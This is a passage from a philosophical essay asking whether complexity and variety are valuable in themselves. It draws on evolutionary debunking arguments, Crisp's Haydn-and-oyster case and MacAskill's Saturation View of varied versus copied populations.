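The pill example suggests that we don't value complexity in itself, but it doesn't explain why complicated things so often attract us, even before we know whether they are good for anything. The by-product claim has to explain this attraction.

Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter*. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of an animal's genes, but the animal knows nothing about genes. It can't work out that sugar in autumn will become the fat that keeps it alive through the winter to mate in spring. Evolution gave it a brain that finds apples delicious, so it only has to learn how to get more of them. When our ancestors became able to plan further ahead, they planned how to get the things they already enjoyed. That is why people use birth control and listen to Bach on CD, whether or not this leaves them more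 descendants.

Yudkowsky explains curiosity in the same way. An animal that knew how often aimless exploration pays off could explore for that reason alone, without enjoying it. Our ancestors didn't know this, but those who felt drawn to certain kinds of problem left more descendants. He thinks we also evolved tastes for novelty, complexity, elegance and challenge.

Yudkowsky describes boredom as selective. People get bored with playing one level of a video game, even if a few pixels change colour, but not with breathing or obeying the same laws of physics every day. Boredom lifts when there is still something to learn. He argues that a mind could explore without any such feeling. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would spend some of its resources looking for better methods, and would repeatedly use the best one it had found. Almost any mind benefits from some exploration,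 but liking novelty is only one way to bring it about.

One reader objected that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years, and that they buy a new car every year for status, without expecting to learn anything.

Schmidhuber has a mathematical theory of what makes something interesting. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an observer that stores everything it perceives and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. To this observer, the fewer bits it needs to encode something, given what it already knows, the more beautiful that thing is. The thing is interesting only while the observer is still finding ways to shorten the encoding. If B is the beauty of some data D to an observer whose state at time t is O(t), then its interestingness I is the rate at which B increases:

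I(D, O(t)) ~ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

The observer's reward for learning is the number of bits it saves. Suppose it needs 1,000 bits to store a month of weather. It then notices that rain usually follows a west wind, so it can store the same month in 600 bits, and its reward is 400. If it goes over the same records again and finds nothing new, it gets no reward.

This explains why a dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring. In the dark room, the observer can soon predict everything it will see. The noise is always different, but no rule can shorten the record of it. Schmidhuber's observer prefers data with regularities it hasn't discovered yet, which sounds very much like a taste for organized complexity.

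But the observer enjoys making complex things simpler. A listener finds a symphony rewarding as she discovers its patterns. Once she knows them all, the reward stops, although the score is as complex as ever. The same symphony might sound like noise to a beginner and bore its conductor. If this is why we like complex music, our liking depends on how much we have left to learn from it, whereas the complexity that is supposed to have intrinsic value belongs to the music itself.

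Schmidhuber recommends building curiosity into artificial agents from the start, because an agent with limited computing power and few outside rewards might take far too long to discover that curiosity is useful. The same reasoning may explain why evolution would have built curiosity into animals. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity could harm the agent.

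### Infants and a toy in a box

Something like this preference may appear in the first year of life. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, tested for it in 7- and 8-month-olds. In their first experiment, 42 infants watched animations of a box that opened and closed repeatedly, sometimes with a toy inside. The toy was always there the first time. After that, each animation had its own probability that the toy would appear, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. An eye tracker ended the animation when the infant looked away for a full second. The infants sat on the laps of their parents, who wore visors and listened to music on headphones so that they wouldn't influence the result.

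The researchers measured each event's complexity by how much it would surprise an ideal observer that starts out expecting both outcomes equally and updates its expectations as it watches. The complexity is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave the event. For example, if the toy has been there ten times out of ten, the observer gives it a probability of 11/12 of being there the next time. Seeing the toy again then carries about 0.13 bits of information, and finding the box empty carries about 3.6.

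Infants were more likely to look away from events that were either very predictable or very surprising. They preferred events of about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to roughly a 42 percent chance of happening. However, in this experiment, an event one standard deviation from average complexity made infants only about 5 percent more likely to look away, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

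The effect was much larger in the second experiment, in which 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes. The figure was 43 percent when the ideal observer also accounted for which toy had come just before. Neither analysis allowed for differences between individual infants, so the results may look somewhat more certain than they are.

*Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites findings that children are least likely to turn away from information of medium complexity and that adults prefer images of medium complexity. The preferred level also seems to change as people learn. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* cites studies in which the highest level of complexity that infants preferred rose with age.

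These findings fit the idea that people attend to things slightly beyond what they already know, but they don't directly test Schmidhuber's theory. A toy that appears at random half of the time carries about one bit of information whenever the box opens, which is close to what the infants liked best. But there is no pattern to find, so an observer trying to compress its experience should soon lose interest. Looking at a box is also very different from judging that complexity is good, and the infants turned away from the most complex events too.

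### Chess players and bitter berries

In adults, the taste for complexity extends to what people like to do, as in Rawls's example of the player who prefers chess to checkers. Rawls called this tendency the Aristotelian principle. The reference entry *Aristotelian principle* (2014) also describes a companion effect, in which we enjoy seeing other people use well-trained abilities and so want to be able to do the same.

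Rawls claimed that the question of justifying this principle doesn't arise, because it is a basic principle of human motivation. He used it to help describe what is good for people with such motives, and he didn't need to suppose that complexity is good in itself. In *A Theory of Justice* he imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and he accepted that the man's good is counting grass if this really is his nature.

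The most general of these accounts, Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), treats every basic value as a substitute for natural selection. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids the poison that would otherwise kill it. These substitutes are sometimes wrong, as when a sweet fruit is poisonous, so evolution kept adding others to refine them. For example, an animal that feels pain will back out of a thorny bush, and one that can also imagine the pain won't step into the bush at all.

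Heylighen lists curiosity among the things these mechanisms regulate, but his main point is that the mechanisms have become numerous and complicated. This helps explain why human values are complex, but not why complexity is one of them. Someone in the LessWrong discussion raised the same distinction against Dmytry.

Dmytry suggested another way a preference for complexity might have evolved. We know our friends in great detail and hardly know strangers at all, and we care less about people the more abstractly we think of them. If the amount of detail in our mental picture of someone roughly indicates whether they belong to our family or tribe, we could have evolved to care more about people we picture in more detail. This is speculation, but if it is true, we respond to the complexity of our picture rather than of the person, since a stranger is just as complex as a friend.

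### What an origin can discredit

On any of these explanations, we would like complex things whether or not complexity is good. According to a debunking argument, our liking them is therefore no evidence that they are good.

But our dislike of pain and our sympathy for others would also have evolved whether or not suffering is bad. If such an evolutionary explanation is enough to show that complexity doesn't matter, it is also enough to show that a child's suffering doesn't matter. Yudkowsky asks "So what?" after describing how evolution gave us our tastes for novelty and complexity.

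Anyone who wants to debunk the value of complexity without debunking every other value has to find a relevant difference between them. One possible difference is that we know pain is bad by feeling it. A person who burns her hand doesn't have to infer that the pain is bad from the fact that she pulls her hand away. We don't seem to know the value of complexity in this way. A complex object may feel nothing, and if a complex experience feels rich or absorbing, that feeling is already part of the welfare of whoever has it. The difference is real, but a determined debunker will reply that evolution also made the badness of pain seem obvious.

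Our liking for complexity is a poor guide to how complex something is if it depends on how much we have left to learn. Sympathy is also unreliable, because it is stronger for a person in front of us than for thousands of people far away. But we can correct our sympathy by thinking about what the distant people are going through, and most of us find that their suffering still seems bad. When we try to correct our liking for complexity by setting aside pleasure, learning and skill, it is much less clear that anything remains, and nothing seemed to remain in the choice between the bell and the arbitrary function.

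A defender of complexity can reply that something can start as a means and become an end in itself. Yudkowsky thinks this happened with novelty. We may have evolved to want it because it led us to explore, but we now want a steady supply of it even though this isn't the most efficient way to explore. Similarly, parental love spread because it helped genes to survive, but mothers still love their children for their own sake.

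This reply shows that people can want complexity for its own sake, but wanting something for its own sake doesn't give it intrinsic value. Misers want money for its own sake, and few of us conclude that money is good in itself. The reply also works only if people want complexity itself rather than something that usually comes with it. Most parents would refuse a device that gave them all the feelings of parenthood in place of their children, which suggests that they want more than the feelings. But a chess player would have little reason to switch to a game with ten times as many rules if it were no more absorbing, challenging or beautiful.

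Wei Dai doubts that even our strongest drives would all survive reflection. He gets bored, but he sees no clear reason to turn his boredom into a preference about what the future should be like, and he sometimes wishes he got bored less easily. He thinks we have to decide which intuitions to turn into preferences, so we need reasons to adopt a drive as a value, not reasons to discard it. Some of the complexity of human minds, such as how easily some people become addicted to gambling, is clearly irrelevant to what we should want, and he sees no proof that the rest is relevant.

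A taste for complexity does badly by this standard, because the usual reasons for keeping it are really about learning, pleasure or skill. But when Wei Dai thought about sympathy for long enough, it became unclear to him why he would want to keep that either. Most people would sooner give up this way of reflecting than sympathy, and if they do, they can't use the method to dismiss complexity. Another participant in that exchange noticed that the result depends heavily on where one starts. He would start by protecting his values from simplification, whereas Wei Dai would start by lowering that protection, and they could end up with very different values.

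## Haydn's life or the life of a very long-lived oyster

The bell and the arbitrary function gave equal amounts of pleasure, so choosing the simpler one meant giving up no pleasure. If people would give up an enormous amount of pleasure to have a more complex life, that would be much stronger evidence that they value complexity. A well-known thought experiment about the composer Joseph Haydn seems to show that they would.

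In *Haydn and the Oyster*, Roger Crisp (1997) asks you to imagine that you are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers you either Haydn's life or an oyster's. Haydn will write wonderful music, influence the development of the symphony, travel, and be successful and popular. The oyster will feel only mild sensual pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, which will end at seventy-seven, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

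Suppose Haydn enjoys 100 units of pleasure a year, after subtracting any pain, and the oyster enjoys one. Over his 77 years, Haydn enjoys 7,700 units. The oyster reaches that total after 7,700 years, and after a million years it has had about 130 times as much pleasure as he did. If its pleasure were fainter, the oyster would still catch up, but later. At a hundredth of a unit a year, it would take 770,000 years.

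The choice between Haydn's life and the oyster's is a problem for hedonism about welfare, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for whoever lives it. The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham measured the value of a pleasure by its intensity and duration, so for him a faint pleasure that lasts long enough must be worth more than Haydn's whole life. Yet many people say they would choose the human life over an oyster life of any length, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*.

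Plato had already used an oyster against hedonism in the *Philebus*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, Socrates describes a life of perfect pleasure with the mental life of an oyster, and his opponent Protarchus gives up because such a creature couldn't appreciate its pleasure. Hedonists can reply that a pleasure nobody is aware of isn't a pleasure, but this reply doesn't apply to Crisp's oyster, which does feel its pleasure.

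The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart introduced the long lifespan in *The Nature of Existence* (1927). Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, explains that McTaggart compared a million years of rich human life with a much longer "oyster-like" life with very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart accepted that the oyster-like life would eventually be better, and at some point a million times better. With the numbers above, that would take 100 trillion years.

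### Changing one thing at a time

The soul in heaven has to decide which life would be better for itself. If complexity explains why people choose Haydn, that would show complexity improves a life for whoever lives it, though it wouldn't settle the choice between two equally happy minds. But Haydn's life differs from the oyster's in many other ways, so complexity may not be the explanation.

One difference between the two lives is the intensity of their pleasure. If the oyster's pleasure were as strong as anything Haydn ever felt, some people would now choose the oyster, but others would still refuse. Kraut discusses a child who always chooses to taste chocolate cake in Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any illusory experience they choose for two years at a time. Kraut thinks that however satisfied the child is, her life is missing a great deal because her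 experience is so narrow.

If we take away Haydn's achievements instead, he never writes a note and spends seventy-seven years listening to other people's music, travelling and seeing his friends. Most people would probably still prefer this to being the oyster, so achievement may be one reason they prefer Haydn's life, but it isn't the only one. Giving the oyster an achievement, such as growing the finest pearl in the ocean without knowing it, wouldn't make its life much more tempting either.

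Friendship seems to make a bigger difference than complexity. A creature like a contented dog, glad to see the same companion every morning for ten thousand years, would have a much simpler mind than Haydn's but a far more attractive life than the oyster's. It would need a more complex brain than an oyster's to recognize its companion, but if it used the extra brainpower to tell apart thousands of kinds of sand instead, its life would hardly be more appealing than the oyster's.

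We can remove Haydn's knowledge by putting him in the experience machine without telling him. His friends and audiences there don't exist, and nearly everything he believes about his life is false. Nozick thought people in the machine would be missing a lot. Kraut argues that someone who enjoys Bach there is no worse off for being wrong about where the music comes from. Either of them could still prefer the deceived Haydn's life to the oyster's. This is the best support so far for valuing complexity, because Haydn has lost his knowledge, real friends and achievements, but his experience is as complex as before.

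But it is also just as varied. To remove the variety, suppose Haydn relives his best day over and over for ten thousand years, forgetting it every night. Each day is as complex as ever, and he is never bored. Many people would still rather have his seventy-seven different years, even though they contain less pleasure.

The last variation keeps the complexity of Haydn's life and removes everything else. A creature feels an intricate pattern of faint tingles, with as many connected parts as Haydn's experience. The pattern is neither repetitive nor random, but it is the same every day. The creature enjoys it exactly as much as the oyster enjoys its warmth. It achieves nothing, loves nobody and understands nothing. If complexity were the main reason to choose Haydn, this life would be much better than an oyster life of the same length, but it is hard to see why anyone would prefer one to the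 other. Someone who does prefer the tingles may be imagining them as beautiful, like the view through a kaleidoscope, and then the beauty could explain the preference.

Kraut thinks the "integrated complexity" of human experience helps make it better than an oyster's, just as all the tastes in a dinner, not only the spices, make it good to eat. A man looking at a painting takes in its colours, wonders what the artist meant and feels several emotions, all of which make the experience good for him. But people already value most of these things. The example suggests that a complex experience can be better when it combines good things, but it gives no reason to value a complex pattern of tingles.

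The philosopher Derek Parfit had a similar case in which the simpler life is a human one. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) quotes his comparison between a "Century of Ecstasy" and a "Drab Eternity", an endless life that is always barely worth living because the only good things in it are muzak and potatoes. Parfit thought the century would be better for him. The Drab Eternity is monotonous, but whoever lives it still has a human mind. People can therefore reject endless small pleasures even when they don't have to become a simpler creature to get them.

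### Judges who know both pleasures

John Stuart Mill, Bentham's student, tried to defend hedonism by arguing that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both. If these competent judges wouldn't give up one pleasure for any amount of the other, the first is of higher quality. For example, someone who has enjoyed both Shakespeare and a good meal can tell us that no number of meals would make up for never reading Shakespeare.

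The obvious objection is that nobody making the comparison has ever lived as an oyster. Kraut, who isn't a hedonist himself, replies that he knows from experience what a mildly pleasant taste is like, and he judges that a life containing only that would be worse than a good human life, however long it lasted. This is a reasonable answer about the taste itself. But Kraut has only ever had it with a human mind, which can compare it with better tastes and wonder when it will end. He can learn little from a minute of tasting something bland about what it is like to be a creature that has never known anything else.

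Adults judging childhood are perhaps closer to the judges Mill needs, because they once had simpler minds. Kraut says they can see that growing up made better things available to them. However, they remember childhood with adult minds, and may have forgotten how absorbing it was to look for beetles all afternoon.

Even if the judges are reliable, their verdict may not help hedonism. Van der Deijl (2018), in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, revives an objection from Moore. If two pleasures are equally intense and last equally long, but one is better because it is nobler, then nobility seems to be good in addition to pleasure. Mill could reply that nobility counts only because it makes an experience more pleasant. But it isn't clear how nobility would do that, and if Haydn's experiences are more pleasant by only a finite amount, an oyster that lives long enough will still have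 as much pleasure in total.

### Trusting the sum

Other hedonists accept that a long enough oyster life would be better than Haydn's, and explain why people resist this conclusion. One explanation is that nobody can imagine such long periods. A million years and a billion years both feel like "a very long time", even though the second is a thousand times longer, so people may be overlooking the oyster's extra pleasure. But people who think no length of oyster life is enough would also be indifferent to the extra years, so their indifference could follow from their view rather than from a failure of imagination.

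Hedonists can also say that people mistakenly imagine the oyster getting bored. A person in a warm bath would be desperate to get out by the second day, but the oyster never gets bored. We can correct for this by imagining that we lose our memory every minute, so that the millionth year feels as fresh as the first. This makes the oyster's life less frightening, but it also removes one of the few things that made it recognizable as a life we could have. Some people may refuse it because becoming the oyster seems too much like dying.

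Some hedonists accept the conclusion, as McTaggart did. The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* dismisses people who think the case refutes hedonism as "those who are wrong". This position is easier to defend than it first looks, because rejecting the conclusion also has drawbacks.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use a row of goods, each slightly worse than the one before, to explain the difficulty. Suppose twenty small steps lead from Haydn's kind of life down to the oyster's, and that living twice as long always makes up for one step. Then about 81 million years as an oyster would be as good as Haydn's seventy-seven. If no length of oyster life is enough, then somewhere in the row, enough years of one kind of life must be better than any number of years of the next, which is hard to believe when the next is only slightly worse.

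Kraut doesn't think he needs to explain why an oyster's life, however long, can never be better than Haydn's. He compares it to grading, where a student who writes many C papers is still worse than one who writes fewer papers but gets A's. But a series of papers could go from an A to a C in tiny steps, and it would be odd if, at one of those steps, no number of the slightly worse papers could make up for the drop in quality.

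### Adding other goods to pleasure

Van der Deijl accepts that only what affects our experience can affect our welfare, but he rejects hedonism. He proposes that novelty, the experience of compassion, a sense of self-understanding and the aesthetic side of experience can also make a life better, as long as the person enjoys them. Haydn had many such experiences and the oyster has almost none, so Van der Deijl's view explains why Haydn's life is better than an equally pleasant oyster life of the same length.

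A longer list of goods doesn't by itself stop the oyster from catching up. If we give Haydn another 50,000 units for everything on the list, he has 57,700, and the oyster overtakes him after 57,700 years. Haydn stays ahead forever only if there is also a limit on how much the oyster's pleasure can contribute. For example, if each year's pleasure counts for 1 percent less than the year before, the oyster's total never exceeds 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 units.

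Van der Deijl thinks hedonists have no good reason to discount pleasure in this way. If pleasure is all that matters, the same feeling should be worth as much in year 8,000 as in year one. Crisp suggested that the oyster's life might keep getting more enjoyable without ever becoming as enjoyable as Haydn's, but van der Deijl objects that a constant feeling must eventually add up to more than any finite amount. The hedonist Ben Bramble holds that a pleasure adds nothing to a life unless it feels different from earlier ones. Van der Deijl points out that this makes novelty matter as well as pleasure. Anyone who already values novelty can accept the discount more easily, because a repeated experience is less novel.

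Complexity matters only indirectly here. Novelty depends on how an experience compares with earlier ones, so even a simple taste can be new. Compassion needs a mind that can understand others, but a simple embrace is still valuable for the affection in it. If van der Deijl is right, we can explain the preference for Haydn without adding complexity to the list.

### Choosing an interesting life

Some psychologists have argued that an interesting life is good in its own right. The philosopher Lorraine Besser and the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi define a psychologically rich life as one full of experiences that engage and arouse the mind. In *The psychologically rich life* (2020), they write that such a life usually has a lot of complexity, variety and deep emotion, but needn't be happy or meaningful. Their example is Natalya, a programmer who watches sad films because she wants to feel sad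 and drags her family to seedy motels because she hates planning ahead.

Besser and Oishi don't count complexity unless it engages someone. One student saw a man studying shirtless in the lounge of an apartment building, although it wasn't especially hot. The experience was new and somewhat mysterious, but it didn't change how she saw anything or stir many emotions, so they say it added no richness. They treat being interesting as the basic good, and complexity as one of the things that usually make an experience interesting.

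In *A Psychologically Rich Life* (2021), Oishi and the psychologist Erin Westgate discuss surveys from nine countries: Angola, Germany, India, Japan, Norway, Portugal, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The surveys asked people to choose just one of a happy, a meaningful or a psychologically rich life. The happy life was the most common choice, and between 7 and 17 percent, depending on the country, chose the psychologically rich life. A separate question asked people to name their greatest regret and say how undoing it would have changed their lives. A substantial minority said their lives would have been psychologically richer.

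These answers suggest that some people would trade happiness for a more interesting life. The others may value richness too, since a person can value all three and still put happiness first. But the answers don't show that people value complexity itself. Someone who wishes she had moved abroad at twenty probably wishes she had known the places and people there, and may never have thought about how complex her life would have been.

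Like Mill's judges, everyone who answered the surveys already had a complex mind. Their choices are good evidence about which lives would suit creatures like them, and some evidence that welfare involves more than the quantity of pleasure. They are much weaker evidence about whether a simpler creature is missing anything, since an oyster doesn't feel the loneliness that Haydn would feel without friends.

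We can also imagine a being as far above Haydn as he is above the oyster. It has tried pleasures like ours and says it wouldn't swap an hour of its own life for any number of human lives. By Mill's standard, it is at least as competent to compare its life with ours as a human who has sat in a warm bath is to compare a human life with an oyster's. Most of us would want a better reason than its preference before agreeing that all our lives together are worth less than that hour. The oyster's defender can likewise ask us for a better reason than our preference for Haydn's life.

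## A world of different minds or a world of copies

Many people would rather have Haydn's seventy-seven different years than ten thousand years of repeating his best day, even if he forgot each repetition overnight. A similar choice arises between populations, where one person's life can repeat another's. *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, describes two worlds that differ in this way. MacAskill is developing the draft's theory with Christian Tarsney.

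In the first world, Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives. Hardly any two of these lives are alike, and some are slightly better than others. The second world, Homogeneity, has just as many people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, even though nobody in it is better off than the people in Homogeneity.

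### Why standard theories favour the copies

Almost every well-known theory of which populations are better satisfies two principles. Under Pareto, if the same people exist in two worlds, and the first is better for at least one of them and worse for nobody, the first world is better. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare, whoever those people are.

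Suppose Variety contains only a painter with a welfare of 100, a farmer with 99 and a sailor with 98. If we raise the farmer and the sailor to 100 and change nothing else about them, the new world is better than Variety by Pareto. Homogeneity contains three copies of the painter, each with a welfare of 100. It has the same welfare levels as the new world, so the two are equally good by Anonymity. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

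Anyone who disagrees has to give up one of the principles, and Anonymity is the natural one to reject, because the world of the painter, farmer and sailor differs from the world of three painters in more than who has which level of welfare. MacAskill keeps a weaker version of Anonymity that applies only when both worlds contain the same kinds of life. He has to restrict Pareto too, because raising people's welfare might also make their lives more alike, and the loss of variety could outweigh the gain.

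Nobody has yet had to choose between a world of different minds and a world of copies. MacAskill thinks digital minds could force the choice, because a future civilisation could search for the mind that produces the most welfare from a given amount of resources, and then run copies of it everywhere. On nearly every existing theory, that would be the best possible future. People sometimes call it tiling the universe with hedonium, which is much the same as the orgasmium that Wei Dai's alien wanted. If several designs tied for first place, a mixture of them would be just as good on these theories as copies of one, but no better.

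If everyone in Homogeneity is a copy of one woman, the husband and friends she has in Variety don't exist there. As a commenter on Forethought's newsletter pointed out, the copies must then be deceived about nearly all their relationships. Someone could reject Homogeneity for that reason without caring about variety.

In *Valuing Diversity* (2024), the legal scholar Michael Livermore imagines a society that sends ships full of frozen embryos to distant stars, where each ship becomes a permanent colony of about a million people. The society can send many ships with genetically identical sets of embryos, or fewer ships with a different set on each. The identical colonies would stay extremely similar, but everyone in them would have real friends and a life worth living. Livermore stipulates that the colonists don't mind having copies, and that the extra ships more than make up for the risk that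 one disaster could destroy every identical colony. Total welfare is then higher if the colonies are identical, but he thinks we still have some reason to make them different.

He calls his view heteric welfarism, from the Greek word for "different". On this view, a world is better if its inhabitants have more varied experiences, just as it is better if they have more welfare or share it more fairly. Variety in genes, or in landscapes that nobody sees, has no value of its own. The extinction of a species can be bad because a way of experiencing the world disappears with it. The view also implies that there is some reason to create new kinds of minds.

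### Four arguments for variety

In his first argument, MacAskill imagines a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything people have felt so far. A civilisation could produce this moment, but with the same resources it could produce a very slightly better one, so it repeats the better one almost endlessly and nobody ever experiences the first. To MacAskill this feels like a tremendous loss. He connects this intuition with the principle of plenitude, which he traces to Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz, among others. According to this principle, a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create many kinds of worthwhile life instead of only the best kind.

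He also appeals to what we want within one life. He thinks that most of us, given an enormously long life, would choose many different wonderful experiences over the single best one repeated for ever, even if we could never get bored. Some philosophers, including C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, held that to judge an outcome impartially, we should ask how good it would be to live through every life in it. Someone who did that in Homogeneity would live the same life billions of times.

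A third argument draws on art and achievement. Michelangelo's *David* seems to have more value than any replica of it, and reaching the South Pole first seems a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth time. Perhaps an original life or experience is also worth more than a repeat of it. But the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wonders in *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos* (2023) whether we prize a unique painting only because we are used to paying more for scarce things. The first people to reach the South Pole also had a harder journey than most who followed them, which could explain much of our admiration.

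MacAskill's remaining argument is that valuing variety helps to solve some well-known problems in population ethics. As a reader pointed out in response to *The Saturation View*, the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing his draft of the same name, this supports his theory rather than the intuition about the two worlds. It might be a good reason to adopt the theory even if that intuition were weak.

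Two arguments could explain away that intuition. Variety helps people explore and learn, so we may be mistaking something useful for something good in itself. We are also unsure what is good, and a varied future is more likely to include some of it. MacAskill accepts both as reasons to want variety, but Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he allows for them.

That does little to answer the debunkers. If boredom evolved because it made animals explore, we should expect repetition to seem bad even in an imaginary case where exploring is useless.

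### How value saturates

To turn the intuition into a theory, MacAskill and Tarsney sort experiences into types by what they are like, for example joyful or awestruck, visual or tactile, simple or complex. How much welfare an experience contains is not part of its type. The types form a kind of landscape, with similar types closer together. Two shades of cosiness might be neighbours, while the thrill of a discovery would be far from both. The theory could sort whole lives instead, but MacAskill leans towards experiences.

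Each experience adds its welfare at its own point in the landscape and, to a lesser extent, at points nearby. A function then converts the total welfare at each point into value. The function is concave, so each extra unit of welfare adds less value than the one before, and it is bounded, so the value at any point can approach a maximum but never reach it. MacAskill compares this to shining tiny lamps on a colour wheel. Increasing the current in the red lamps brightens the red part by less and less, and never lights up the blue part.

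In symbols, the value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

where s is a point in the landscape, μ measures the size of its regions, and C(s) is the most value available at s. I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the positive and negative welfare that have accumulated there, and φ is the bounded concave function.

A simple example has two types of pleasant experience, too far apart to affect each other. The value of each type is f(x) = 1 − e^(−x), where x is that type's total welfare.

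| Welfare in one type | Welfare in the other | Value of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 |

Four units of welfare are worth much more split between the two types than all in one. Even two units, one in each type, are worth more than four in the same type. If the two types were so similar that each experience counted fully towards both, splitting the welfare would make no difference.

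In the draft, value saturates far more slowly than in this example, whose numbers make copies look almost worthless. If it took a trillion units of welfare to do what one unit does in the example, the second unit would be worth only about a trillionth less than the first. For populations like ours, the theory therefore gives nearly the same answers as adding up everyone's welfare. MacAskill compares this to the relationship between Newton's mechanics and modern physics, which give noticeably different answers only in unusual conditions.

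The upper limit on value helps the Saturation View avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If value is just total welfare, then for any population of wonderful lives, there is a better one consisting of a huge number of lives barely worth living. On the Saturation View, barely good experiences can cover only a small part of the landscape of possible experiences, so no number of them can match a world full of varied and excellent ones. The limit also rules out some reckless gambles. If an outcome is worth a tenth of the maximum, having it for certain is better than a gamble with less than a one-in-ten chance of any prize, however large, and otherwise nothing.

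But the theory has to assume that barely good experiences occupy only a small part of the landscape. A reader of the forum announcement called this an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives could be just as varied as excellent ones. MacAskill replies in the draft that some experiences, such as creative insight, can't be only barely pleasant. He also says that we may shape the landscape to fit our considered judgements, including that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. That is a legitimate way to build a theory, but a theory deserves less credit for avoiding a conclusion if we designed it to do so.

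Livermore suggests that variety may help explain why the conclusion seems repugnant. The philosopher David Heyd asked what would be good about a world "swarming" with people whose lives are barely worth living. Livermore notices that the word makes these people sound alike. If their lives were as varied as those in a smaller, happier world, he thinks it would be less obvious that preferring the larger world is repugnant.

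### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously better. He wrote in a comment on Forethought's newsletter that moving from Homogeneity to Variety requires making some particular person's life worse without making anyone else's better. You can tell her that the universe is now more varied, but neither she nor anyone else gains from that. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks we should judge a utopia by asking "How good is it to live in?" rather than how interesting it is to look at.

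*The Reified Referent*, a forum post that builds on Thornley's objection, imagines two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In the first world, one person has a foot massage while the other eats a wonderful meal. In the second, both eat the meal. The massage and the meal are equally good, so neither person would be better off in the other world. On the Saturation View, the first world is still better. The post argues that this ranking makes sense only if we imagine a spectator who looks into both rooms and gets bored.

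MacAskill replies to Thornley in a follow-up post, again titled *The Saturation View*. He accepts that Variety isn't better for each person in it, but says it contains a better pattern. If a pattern can never count unless someone benefits from it, art, knowledge and the natural environment can't have value of their own either. This reply won't persuade someone who already thinks only welfare matters, but it shows how much Thornley's principle rules out.

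The sealed rooms raise a similar question about equality. If two people who will never meet have a welfare of 2 and 10, many would prefer a world where both have 6, even though nobody ever feels the inequality. The forum post admits this is a difficulty. But the cases differ because equality at 6 is better for the person who had 2, whereas the massage is no better for anyone than the meal. A closer comparison would be lowering the luckier person from 10 to 2, which makes them equal but helps nobody. Most people find that hard to defend, and Livermore acknowledges that heteric welfarism faces a similar objection.

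MacAskill's other reply goes back to the example of a single life. If I choose many different joys over one perfect moment repeated, most moments of my life will be less than perfect, but this is not unfair to any moment, because my life as a whole is better. He suggests that we might think of all beings as parts of one collective person. The comparison needs something like this, because variety among the moments of my life makes my life richer, but nobody's life becomes richer just because other people's lives vary.

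### Boredom and large numbers

Another objection is that we imagine the people in Homogeneity as bored, because we can't really imagine repetition without tedium. But their welfare is by definition as high as anyone's in Variety, and that level already takes into account any harm that sameness does them. If we then rate the world lower for its sameness, we count that harm twice.

This objection also threatens MacAskill's argument from a single life. One reader of his follow-up imagined choosing between an amazing experience and a slightly lesser one, with no memory of having had either. He would pick the amazing one every time. The repetition seems bad only when we look at the whole series from outside, which is when boredom is most likely to mislead us.

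Schwitzgebel imagines a goldfish that never gets bored because it forgets everything after thirty seconds. It swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, and is delighted each time to meet the same stones, reeds and another goldfish. If we stopped it and explained the situation, it would still want to see what was round the next bend. He concludes that repeating a good thing adds value, though perhaps less than the first time. MacAskill agrees with this. But Schwitzgebel thinks endless laps are infinitely good if the value of each new lap doesn't shrink towards zero. On the Saturation View, that value does shrink towards zero, even though the fish enjoys every lap as much as the first.

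Wei Dai compares boredom with scope insensitivity, the tendency to care little more about a hundred strangers than about one. Most people wouldn't pay a hundred times as much to see a film a hundred times, or to save a hundred strangers instead of one. Yet people often call scope insensitivity an error and treat boredom as worth keeping. Wei Dai says that any argument for valuing lives in proportion to their number should not apply equally well to repeat viewings of a film.

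Rewatching a film differs from adding another copy of the same life in a way that counts against MacAskill. We watch a film for what we get out of it, so when we stop enjoying it, we have no reason to watch it again. In Homogeneity, however, the last copy enjoys her life as much as the first. Only the person imagining the world might have lost interest, and failing to care about the billionth copy looks more like scope insensitivity than boredom. Wei Dai's own guess was somewhat more favorable to MacAskill, as he expected that, after careful thought, we would give up some of our boredom and care more about strangers, but not fully in proportion to their number.

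### A twin in another galaxy

If you learned that a clone of you had the same wonderful experience as you last week, you probably wouldn't think yours had been any less good. A commenter on the newsletter who has an identical twin asked whether he now has less moral worth than other people.

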